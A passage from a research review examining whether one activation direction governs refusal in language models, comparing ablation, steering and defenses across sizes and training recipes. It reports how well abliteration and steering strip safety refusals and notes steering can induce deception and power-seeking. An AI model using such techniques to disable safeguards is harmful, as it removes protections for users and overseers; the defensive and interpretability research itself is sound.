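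Marbut and colleagues next computed vectors from the output of individual experts. A vector from the best expert anywhere in the model recovered 78% of the full steering effect on average, while one from an expert in the same layer as the full vector recovered 54%. With a safety prompt in Mixtral, the same-layer expert recovered 9% or less. Much of the refusal signal must therefore come from other experts, from attention or from earlier layers. But these components all write to the same residual stream, so a single direction there can capture their combined contribution.

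The number of attention heads involved in refusal also differs from the number of directions. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) traced how models go from detecting a harmful or politically sensitive request to refusing it. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Frank found an attention head in the middle layers that helps start this process and later heads that strengthen it. Refusal did not depend on a single head. In Phi-4-mini, intervening on the main head left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left 8.

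Frank also compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four pairs from the same generation. In every pair, the most influential head had less effect in the larger model. Larger models may spread refusal over more heads, but this doesn't mean they need more directions. If ten heads each add 1 to the component along r, the total is 10, and ablating r removes all of it, just as if one head had supplied the whole 10.

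### Above 72 billion parameters

The size comparisons by Arditi and colleagues, Siu and colleagues, and Frank all go up to 72 billion parameters. Frank writes that behaviour beyond that size "remains unknown". Marbut and colleagues had the computing resources to test only small and medium-sized mixture-of-experts models. They expect their findings to carry over to full-size ones because similar methods worked in dense models, which have no experts.

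Results from distilled models can't replace tests on their larger teachers, because a student model learns to imitate its teacher's text and could do so with a different internal mechanism. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of two models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, has 671 billion parameters, and the teacher of Qwen3 8B has 235 billion. The two students of DeepSeek-R1 responded similarly to the same opening sentences, so they may have inherited some refusal behavior from it. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test those sentences on DeepSeek-R1 itself, but they suggest doing so.

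Parameter counts also become harder to compare at this scale. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model uses only about 22 billion parameters for each token, so by one measure it is smaller than the 72-billion-parameter dense models that researchers have already tested. A size comparison that included it would have to consider both numbers. Researchers can test whether one direction controls refusal in open models, but only the developers of proprietary models could test theirs, because outsiders can't read or change the activations.

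## Does model size cause the differences, or do training and measurement?

Removing one direction by the same method can have very different effects in two models of nearly the same size. Winninger found the direction with difference-in-means and got an answer rate of 65% in Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model that answers without reasoning first, and 7% in Qwen3 8B. Three other ways of finding a single direction also worked far better in the older model. Among the smallest models, one informal project got about 96% in Qwen3 1.7B and 21% in Llama 3.2 1B.

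Size alone does not seem to determine whether one direction is enough, because models of similar size can have very different rates. The difference-in-means rate fell by 58 percentage points between Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, which has only about a billion more parameters. Within Qwen3, it fell by 74 points between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, an eightfold increase in size. Size may still matter among models that share a training recipe, but some other difference between the two generations of Qwen seems to matter almost as much.

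Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases from the same developers. Abliteration is a common name for ablation made permanent in a model's weights. One pair, OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B, has the same number of parameters and layers. After edits that removed refusal directions, the newer model refused 37 percentage points more of the 972 harmful test prompts than the older one did. Across all five pairs, the difference ranged from −1 to +37 points, so newer models don't always keep more of their refusals.

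Size can't explain the OLMo result, but architecture might. Both models rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which restores part of an ablated direction. When Young corrected one of the methods for this, the gap between the two models was still 57 points. However, the newer model uses a different kind of attention in most of its layers, so training isn't the only remaining explanation. Young cites an earlier test of 24 open models in which the effect of ablation did not depend on size. Safety training and architecture predicted it best.

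### Changing only the training

To test training directly, researchers can take one model and change how it learns to refuse. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, did this with three chat models. They wrote long refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. They then fine-tuned the models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. Finally, they ablated the single direction that reduced refusals most while leaving the output mostly coherent, and tested the models on 550 harmful questions. These are the refusal rates:

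| Model | Original | Original, ablated | Retrained | Retrained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |

Training had a far larger effect than size in this experiment. The retrained Qwen models kept 76 to 83 percentage points more refusal after ablation than the originals. Doubling the size from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters changed the result by less than 6 points with either kind of training. All three models are small, so the experiment doesn't test whether size matters more above 7 billion parameters.

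Abu Shairah and colleagues think that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction and that longer ones spread it over several. Their results fit this idea, but they removed only one direction at a time, so they couldn't count how many the retrained models use. They also took their candidate directions from the prompt, before the retrained models write their neutral overview. If refusal is determined only after the overview, a direction from the prompt may not capture it, and a single direction from a later token might still control it. Reasoning models pose a similar problem because the text they have already written can sustain a refusal.

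The researchers' own measurements also count against a simple version of their explanation. Ablation reduced the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts less in the retrained models. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, the distance fell by 38% in the original model and 13% in the retrained one. But a larger remaining distance did not always mean more refusal. In Llama 2 7B, the distance after ablation was 83 in the original model and 61 in the retrained one, yet only the original stopped refusing.

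The experiment also lacks a comparison with models fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the effect may come from the extra safety training rather than the length of the refusals.

Other kinds of training also make refusal harder to ablate. Coalson and Hong achieved this by repeatedly ablating directions during training. Young summarises a study in which training Llama 3 8B against ablation of its refusal direction cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%. In another study that Young cites, adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still had few dimensions. Refusal can therefore become harder to ablate without using more directions.

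### Pruning and distillation

Developers often use different training methods for different model sizes, so even a comparison within one family can confuse the effects of size with those of training. For example, Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning, which removes parts of a larger network, followed by distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one's outputs. Meta reports that the small models learned from the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B during pretraining.

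Distillation alone is unlikely to explain the low rates in the small Llama models. Qwen3 1.7B was also distilled from larger models, and one direction worked very well in it. One direction also stopped most refusals in two models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. But all three models were distilled after pretraining, so they don't rule out an effect of distillation during pretraining. Pruning could also matter. To separate these causes from size, Meta would have to train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch with the same recipe as the 8-billion-parameter one.

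The four Qwen3 models that Winninger tested make a fairer size comparison, because Alibaba distilled all of them from larger Qwen3 models. They still differ in more than size, and the results for the larger ones depend heavily on the method.

### How the scoring can favour one size

Phrase matching detects refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". It overstates the answer rate when it misses refusals worded differently, and understates it when it counts answers that begin with an apology as refusals. If larger models vary the wording of their refusals more, phrase matching will make ablation seem more effective in them than it is. Ablation will seem less effective than it is if they add more apologies and warnings to real answers.

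Young expected phrase matching to find fewer refusals than WildGuard, a classifier that judges whether a response is a refusal. When Young matched phrases in the first 100 tokens, the two methods agreed on average, but their results for individual models differed by a mean of 7 percentage points, so the average agreement doesn't help much when comparing two models. In a comparison with human labels that Young cites, phrase matching had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, WildGuard 0.61 and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No one has checked WildGuard against human labels on ablated models, whose responses may be more unusual than those it was trained on.

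AI judges can also differ in what they count as an answer. Winninger describes Llama 3.2 1B agreeing to a hacking request and writing a script that did nothing useful. A lenient judge would count this as an answer, but a strict one would not, because it contains no harmful information. Winninger finds such responses extremely common in small models.

Suppose ablation makes a small and a large model each agree to 80 of 100 requests, and a strict judge counts only useful answers. If half of the small model's answers and nine-tenths of the large model's are useful, their scores are 40% and 72%. Strict scoring therefore makes ablating one direction look less effective in small models, as may have happened in Qwen 2.5. It can't explain the fall in Qwen3, where the smallest model had the highest rate.

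Winninger's strict and lenient judges disagreed on 16% of responses, so their rates could differ by at most 16 points, much less than the 58-point gap between Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B.

When the gaps between models are small, the choice of judge can reverse their order. Abu Shairah and colleagues rescored their retrained, ablated models with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. With the original judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the highest refusal rate, 96.7%, and the 3-billion-parameter model had the lowest, 90.9%. With Llama Guard, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, 89.3%, and the 3-billion-parameter model had the highest, 94.6%. The researchers write that the two methods differ by at most 4 points, but the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is 7.4 points.

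### Which prompts the models get

A model that refuses fewer prompts before editing has fewer refusals that editing can remove, so Young calculates the share of originally refused prompts that the edited model still refuses. For the difference-in-means results in Qwen3, the overall rates imply that this share is roughly 25% at 1.7 billion parameters, 50% at 4 billion and 93% at 8 billion. The share still rises with size, so the smallest model's lower initial refusal rate doesn't explain the trend.

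Another option is to test only prompts that every model handles as intended. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses sets of four related prompts, two that the models should refuse and two harmless controls. It keeps only the 213 sets on which all six of its models refused and answered as expected. The models therefore behave the same way on the tested prompts, but this selection leaves out borderline requests, where the models may differ most.

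The subjects of the test prompts also affect the results. In Young's comparison of Gemma 2 27B with Gemma 4 31B, the newer model kept more of its refusals overall after direction-based edits. That increase came from 200 prompts about malicious code, and on the public test sets the older model kept more. A comparison of model sizes could depend on the choice of prompts in the same way if larger models have had more safety training on one subject.

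The prompts used to find the direction can cause a different bias. Petrov found that matching harmful and harmless prompts by subject can shrink the gap between the two averages. A smaller gap is harder to estimate.

The error may also grow with the width of the model. Suppose activations have d entries, each of which varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of s. If a researcher averages n harmful and n harmless prompts, the error E in the difference vector has a squared length of about

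E² = 2ds² / n

If the true gap has length g, ablating the estimated direction leaves roughly this fraction of it:

√(E² / (g² + E²))

With s = 1, n = 128 and g = 10, ablation would leave 49% of the gap in a model with 2,048 dimensions and 67% in one with 5,120. If matching shortened the gap to 5 and changed nothing else, ablation would leave 75% and 87%. The wider model would seem to need more directions, although both models have only one.

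This example is simplified. Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, the gap may be longer in larger models, and matching can reduce the variation as well as the gap. Arditi and colleagues found working directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters with only 128 prompts of each kind, so their error must have been smaller than in this example. Researchers can check for the problem by adding prompts. In the example without matching, using ten times as many would reduce the remaining gap to 18% in the narrower model and 27% in the wider one.

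### Choosing the layer and the token

The extra layers in a larger model help a search that tests how much each candidate direction reduces refusals. They may hurt a search that selects by classification accuracy, because many layers can separate the prompts almost perfectly while only a few control refusal. Winninger notes that accuracy on English-only prompts often exceeds 99%, which leaves little basis for choosing between layers. Adding other languages made classification harder, but Winninger's method could still underestimate the effect of single directions more in larger models.

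*From Latents to Wires* (2026) points out that the token positions used in the original search for a refusal direction no longer line up when each prompt has its own reasoning text. It therefore searches across layers at only the token that closes the reasoning, which leaves far fewer candidates. That token can also be a poor choice, as *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found in GPT-OSS-20B. When an older model is compared with a newer reasoning model, the older model's direction may therefore have been chosen from many more candidates.

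### Rounding and chance

Numerical precision matters most when researchers make an ablation permanent by editing the model's weights, because each weight changes only slightly. If the weights have no special alignment with the direction, the typical change in a model with d dimensions is 1/√d of a weight's size, or 2.2% for 2,048 dimensions and 1.4% for 5,120. A low-precision format rounds both models' weights equally coarsely, so it can lose more of the change in the wider model and leave more refusals in place.

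Large models need more memory, so researchers also tend to compress them more. Winninger avoided this difference by loading every model with 4-bit weights. Young ran every model uncompressed, in 16-bit precision, which rules out compression as a cause of the differences between them.

An automated search can give different results from one run to the next, even with the same model and settings. Young repeated ten searches on two small models with a new random seed. The share of prompts still refused changed every time, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. For one method, a gap of 14 points between the two models disappeared in the second run. Young estimates a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single run, which gives about 13 for the difference between two runs, so a gap of less than about 26 points between two models with one run each could easily be chance.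 These figures come from small models and one search tool, so they are only a rough guide to other studies.

### Why random directions are a necessary control

A fall in refusals after an intervention doesn't prove that the chosen direction controls refusal, because disturbing the model in some other way might have had the same effect. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this by adding random vectors to the activations of models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Before steering, the models answered none of the 100 harmful requests. Random steering raised the probability of a harmful answer to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. These figures exclude incoherent responses, which the researchers counted as safe.

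The effect also depended on the layer and the strength of steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors added to the middle layers had the most effect, and those added to late layers had much less. On one test prompt, the rate in this model reached 18% when the added vector was twice as long as the average activation. In Falcon3 7B, it peaked at 3% with a vector three-quarters as long as the average, and stronger steering made the output incoherent. Comparisons across sizes need to test several strengths in each model, because the same strength can be too weak for one model and too strong for another.

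Vectors for harmless concepts had a similar effect. Korznikov and colleagues took such vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and found that they raised the rate of harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The features that did this had almost no cosine similarity with a known refusal direction, so a vector can weaken refusal without pointing along that direction.

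A random control has to change the model's activations about as much as the intervention does. For addition, researchers can give the random vector the same length as the fitted one, as Leung did. Matching lengths doesn't help for ablation, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction typically removes a component only about 1.6% as long as the activation. Ablating a refusal direction may remove much more, so part of its effect could come from disturbing the model more. A stricter test is to ablate a direction fitted between two sets of harmless prompts, as the study of audio models did.

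Vectors for unrelated traits can also provide a stricter control than random vectors in experiments that add a vector. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its answer rate on harmful requests from 4% to 42%. If a refusal vector had produced the same rise, comparing it only with a random vector might have made the effect look specific to refusal.

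Each model needs its own control, because sensitivity to random changes can vary with size, as Winninger found in Qwen3.

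## Does one direction cover every kind of refusal and other safety behaviours?

Most of the size comparisons so far measure refusals of harmful requests. Even if one direction controls those at every size, it may not control refusals that have nothing to do with harm.

Joad and colleagues used eleven sets of prompts to study both kinds, mainly in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six sets cover safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last set comes from XSTest, which is designed to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. However, the set's examples of refused prompts are XSTest's unsafe requests, so its direction may not capture over-refusal.

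### Two groups of refusal directions

The eleven directions in Gemma typically have cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, but they form two groups. Among the safety directions, those for hate speech and help with crimes have a similarity of 0.92. In the other group, those for unanswerable questions and unsupported requests have a similarity of 0.80. Similarities between the groups are usually lower, and the directions for incomplete requests and XSTest are almost orthogonal (−0.06).

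These differences are too large to be sampling noise. New samples of 32 prompts from the same category produced directions with average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99. Subject matter is also unlikely to explain the differences fully, because every set covers many subjects. Politics and law, for example, appear in all eleven.

Despite this, adding almost any of the directions strongly enough made the models refuse nearly everything. The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and without steering, the models refused half of each. At the highest strength, Gemma refused over 90% of both sets with every direction. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both refusal rates near 50%.

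The directions are easier to tell apart at lower strengths, where the model doesn't refuse everything. At a strength of 60, the safety directions made Gemma refuse at least 96% of harmless prompts, while the other group made it refuse 47% to 71%. But that group seems mostly to need more strength. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of harmless prompts. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person had almost the same effect at a strength of 60, with refusal rates of 100% and 66%.

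The choice of direction affects how the model refuses. When researchers steered Gemma with the direction for unsupported requests, every refusal they classified cited the model's limited abilities, even though the prompts were harmful. With the direction for general harmful requests, every refusal cited safety or ethics. The styles were less distinct in Llama, where the direction for unsupported requests produced no majority style.

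### Removing the safety direction

Adding different directions can have the same effect if they share a component. Suppose each direction is a unit vector made from a common core c and a part of its own:

vᵢ = 0.7c + 0.71uᵢ

If the uᵢ are orthogonal to c and to one another, any two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, close to the typical value in Gemma. Adding any of these directions at a strength of 10 adds 7 along the core.

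Ablating one direction has a less general effect than adding one. If a request has an activation of 10v₂, its component along the core is 7. Ablating v₁ removes 4.9v₁ and leaves about 3.6 along the core, which might still be enough to cause a refusal. Adding any of the directions could therefore make the model refuse, even if removing one doesn't stop it from refusing.

The results in Gemma fit this example fairly well. Joad and colleagues ablated one safety direction and tested requests that the model had always refused before. The model still refused 34% of incomplete requests and 45% of each of the other three non-safety types, compared with at most 15% of any safety type. Ablating the direction therefore removed more than half of the refusals that had nothing to do with safety.

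In Llama and Qwen, the rates for the same four types ranged from 11% to 49%. The researchers chose the test prompts based on what Gemma refused, so these two models may have answered some of them before ablation.

A larger test suggests that coverage varies greatly between models. Here the researchers used one direction from a fixed selection of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and measured the share of refusals that ablation overturned:

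| Model | Safety and policy refusals overturned | Other refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |

In Qwen 7B, a direction found from harmful requests controlled three-quarters of the other refusals. In Gemma the share was a quarter, well below what the first test implied, so the figure depends on the prompts or the direction. The Llama figures are also uncertain because that test used prompts that Qwen refused.

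These results can't show an effect of size, because the three main models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the appendix adds only Qwen 1.8B. Coverage was higher in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one for non-safety refusals, and slightly lower for safety refusals. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where they think the directions might be more independent.

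If all the directions share a core, their average should be close to it, because their separate parts would partly cancel. In the example above, ablating the average of eleven directions would remove almost the whole core component. Joad and colleagues report that a direction derived from a mix of prompts from all eleven sets overturned 87% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma.

Their detailed results don't support this. Those percentages match the results for directions from other selections of prompts, namely the fixed selection in Qwen and the best of five samples of short, clearly refused questions in Llama and Gemma. When the researchers took three prompts from each set, the mixed direction overturned only 35%, 38% and 46% on average. So one direction can have a broad effect, but an equal mix of categories doesn't reliably produce one.

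Even within one collection, WildGuardMix, the effect of ablation depended on which prompts were used to estimate the direction. In Gemma, ablating the direction estimated from one selection of prompts overturned 76% of refusals, while ablating the direction from another selection overturned 2%. A weak result for one category may therefore just reflect a poor estimate of its direction.

### A shared core of features

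To look for a common core inside the models, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each z is the strength of one feature. Almost all the strengths are zero for any one token, so the sum has few nonzero terms. Researchers can try to interpret each feature by looking at the prompts that activate it. The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features at each of the three layers studied.

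For each set of prompts, the researchers scored a feature by how often it was active on refused harmful prompts minus how often it was active on answered harmless ones. They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and added the result to the model. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 71% to 100% of harmful prompts, depending on the set. Random features had a much weaker effect.

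The researchers then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each set. Each pair of sets had between 731 and 977 of these features in common. Based on this overlap, they propose that refusal has a core of features common to all eleven sets, plus a longer tail of features for particular styles and subjects. Each refusal direction would then be a different mixture of the same core and parts of the tail. This would explain why the directions have similar effects on whether the model refuses but different effects on the wording.

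The explanation is plausible, but the overlap is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The paper reports that about 880 features appear in all eleven lists at each layer, which is impossible if some pairs of lists share fewer than 800. Each list also has 1,000 features, a hundred times as many as the list used for steering. If many of them score near zero, the lists might overlap because of how the ranking handles near-ties. A better test would compare only the top ten features, or compare the lists with others made from unrelated sets of prompts.

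The features' meanings are uncertain too. GPT-4 labelled each feature after reading the prompts that activated it most. It gave one feature a label about harmful public messages when it read prompts from all the datasets, but a label about unsupported media when it read only requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may represent something common to both, such as a reason not to comply, or it may respond to several unrelated things.

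Even if refusal has a real core of features, one direction might not control it. Joad and colleagues cite another study, which found that some refusal features stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. Like the backup attention heads in other circuits, these features could keep a model refusing after an ablation that would otherwise have stopped it.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

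The features came from the token just before the answer. By then, different reasons for refusing may already have led to the same decision. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared an earlier token, the last one of the user's request, with the last token of the chat template, where researchers usually look for a refusal direction. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

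At the end of the request, the models' activations mostly grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, even when a model wrongly answered a harmful prompt or wrongly refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The models therefore seem to represent harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later. Without the template's closing tokens, Llama 3 refused 59% of harmful prompts instead of 96%.

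Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused 94% of them with the best harmfulness direction and 100% with the best refusal direction. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models, so a judgement of harm may not always be enough to cause a refusal.

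To separate the two directions, the researchers showed the model a request and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. If adding a direction makes a harmless request seem harmful, the answer should change from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction caused this change, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

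This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, but it is less conclusive about what the refusal direction contains. Subtracting the refusal direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction may push the model towards negative answers in general. That could hide a small effect on the model's judgement of harm.

The refusal direction also varied less with the type of harm than the harmfulness direction did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. This agrees with the high similarities between many of the safety directions in Gemma. One refusal direction can cover many kinds of harmful request even if the model represents the harmfulness of each kind differently.

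The finding is consistent with the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal. If a judgement of harm feeds into a later decision to refuse, ablating the direction for that decision could stop the refusal and leave the judgement intact. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its measured judgement of harm hardly changed. They used that judgement to build a detector for harmful prompts. The detector still worked after the fine-tuning, though it can fail on prompts unlike those used to build it.

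Over-refusal is harder to explain this way. If wrongly refused harmless prompts cluster with refused harmful ones at the end of the template, the two kinds of refusal should share a direction there. But Joad and colleagues compared wrongly refused harmless prompts with answered ones and found a direction whose similarity to the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction was only about 0.1. Its similarity to a direction fitted on XSTest was 0.39. The difference could come from the models, since Joad and colleagues used Gemma and Zhao and colleagues did not. It could also mean that over-refusal has its own triggers.

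Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and say they don't know how the two representations change with model size.

### Bias and hallucination

Refusal could be a special case among safety behaviours. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested five steering methods on refusal, bias and hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering succeeded if it made the model answer harmful requests in the refusal tests, or if it reduced bias or hallucination in the other tests.

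The three behaviours start from different levels, so the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. If y is the original score and y′ the score after steering, effectiveness is

(y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Raising a score from 80% to 84% has an effectiveness of 20%, because it closes a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

Refusal responded best to steering. Plain ablation and affine editing, both using a difference-in-means direction, exceeded 50% effectiveness on refusal in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma. Steering against bias never reached 20% effectiveness. The models already scored well on bias, so their remaining errors may be harder to correct.

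Steering had mixed effects on hallucination. It had almost no effect on unsupported factual claims in Gemma and Qwen, but two methods raised Llama's accuracy by roughly 50%. Steering more easily reduced answers that contradicted a supplied text, though the best method differed between models. Siu and colleagues suggest that hallucination may not lie along one axis, whereas refusal has a sharp boundary and plenty of contrasting examples. They did not test this explanation.

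The comparison is also uneven, because removing refusal lets a model use abilities it already has, while reducing hallucination may require it to know more or to notice what it doesn't know. Making a model hallucinate more would be a closer match to making it refuse less.

Steering often changed other behaviours too. Siu and colleagues summarise these side effects with the root mean square of the changes in all the untargeted scores, so that rises and falls don't cancel out. For instance, changes of +3 and −4 percentage points give about 3.5. Social behaviours were the most affected, with one score falling by as much as 76%. Removing refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic, or inclined to agree uncritically with the user. It also lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%, although the effect was negligible in Qwen. Reasoning scores barely changed.

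Refusal was still one of the easier behaviours to steer relative to these side effects. The ratio of effectiveness to side effects was between 4.6 and 9.7 for ablation and affine editing on refusal, compared with at most 1.8 for any method on hallucination. Some methods for steering bias had ratios above 7, but only because they changed little else while having a small effect on bias. Applying a vector only to prompts similar to the targeted ones often reduced the side effects without eliminating them.

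The researchers also tested Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At every size, social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering, and the methods ranked in roughly the same order. All three sizes are small, so these results can't show whether other behaviours become easier or harder to steer in large models.

### Fifty behaviours and one layer

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested whether one vector could induce each of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared steering with simply telling the same model how to behave:

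| Type of behaviour | Score with steering | Score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

One vector can therefore induce some behaviours about as well as an instruction can. Hallucination, sycophancy and power-seeking were among the easiest to amplify, and the hallucination score was over 60 points higher with steering than with a prompt. This supports the suspicion that hallucination seemed hard to steer in the benchmark partly because the goal there was to reduce it.

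Bas and Novak think steering can change a model's general tendencies but can't supply the detailed knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Their data fit this idea, though layer 15 may just be a poor choice for public figures. The ranking also depends on how they measure success. When they varied the steering strength, personas and style cues reached higher peaks than personality traits did.

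Steering produced much worse answers than prompting. Average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompts, while average relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompts. The steering averages may include strengths that were far too high, since trait scores generally peaked at low or moderate strengths while quality kept falling. Still, a high trait score doesn't mean that the vector controlled the behaviour without making the answers worse.

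Across the 50 behaviours, the gap between a vector's positive and negative examples did not predict how well the vector worked (correlation −0.05). Similarly, in Llama 3.2 1B, a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly had little effect on refusal.

### Is refusal unusually easy to steer?

Refusal is easier to remove than bias or hallucination, at least with current methods and in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. One vector can also strongly influence personality traits and some misaligned behaviours, but we can't assume this holds for a typical behaviour. Bas and Novak cite an earlier study in which many behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength, and some moved in the opposite direction.

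One direction may control refusal better than bias or hallucination partly because of how researchers measure refusal. A refusal usually starts with a familiar phrase and offers no further help, so a small change at the start can decide the whole answer. Bias and hallucination can appear anywhere in an answer, and correcting one sentence doesn't correct the next. The advantage is clearest for refusals of harmful requests, because removing the same direction can leave many other refusals in place.

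Neither multi-behaviour study can settle how unusual refusal is. Siu and colleagues removed refusal but did not try to induce it, because earlier work had found that inducing it makes models refuse everything. Bas and Novak induced behaviours but did not include refusal. A direct comparison would have to induce and remove every behaviour in the same models, choose the best layer for each behaviour, and measure the side effects of both inducing and removing it.

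## Does steering work the same way as models grow?

Three studies disagree on whether steering works better in larger models. In Llama 2, steering refusal had less effect in the larger models. In OLMo 2, steering usually worked better in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 32 billion. In Pythia, a family of small research models, the number of steerable concepts rose with model size, from 5 to 9 out of 23. All three studies added or subtracted vectors rather than ablating a direction, so their results show how easily researchers can steer a model but not how many directions govern its refusal.

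### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common version of activation addition, on the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. Each multiple-choice question asked for harmful help and offered one answer that refused and one that complied. The researchers subtracted the activations for complying answers from those for refusing answers and averaged the differences to get one vector per layer. They then added or subtracted the vector at one layer at a time and measured the change in how often the model selected the refusing answer.

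The largest effect at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve, where y is the largest effect and x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the fall comes between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so it would match almost any decline that levels off and is a poor basis for predicting other sizes. Arditi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ablated refusal in the same family. The 7B model was easier to override than the other two, which barely differed.

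Subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it at all three sizes. Ali and colleagues suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal, which left more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. They suspect that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it and outweighs it. They did not test either explanation.

Both patterns could also come from measuring the effect as a change in probability. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are 2, a probability of 88%. Lowering the log-odds by 3 reduces the probability to 27%, a change of 61 percentage points, while raising them by 3 increases it to 99%, a change of only 11 points. If a larger model starts at log-odds of 5, or 99%, lowering them by 3 reduces the probability only to 88%. The log-odds change by 3 in every case, but the probability changes less when the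 model is steered towards refusal or was already more likely to refuse.

An earlier experiment with a refusal vector showed that multiple-choice results may also not carry over to written answers. Siu and colleagues used written answers and also found it harder to induce refusal in models with 70 billion parameters or more. But plain ablation still worked well in those models, so a weaker response to addition doesn't mean that refusal needs more directions.

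### Unwanted behaviour in two sizes of OLMo 2

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 2 7B and 32B to produce examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers. They steered towards four behaviours: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source text. They computed the vectors in four ways, which gave 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and added them at every layer at ten strengths.

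Each combination received a score for how strongly the answers showed the behaviour (s), how coherent they were (c) and how varied their vocabulary was (d). The researchers combined the three with a harmonic mean:

3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

One low score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

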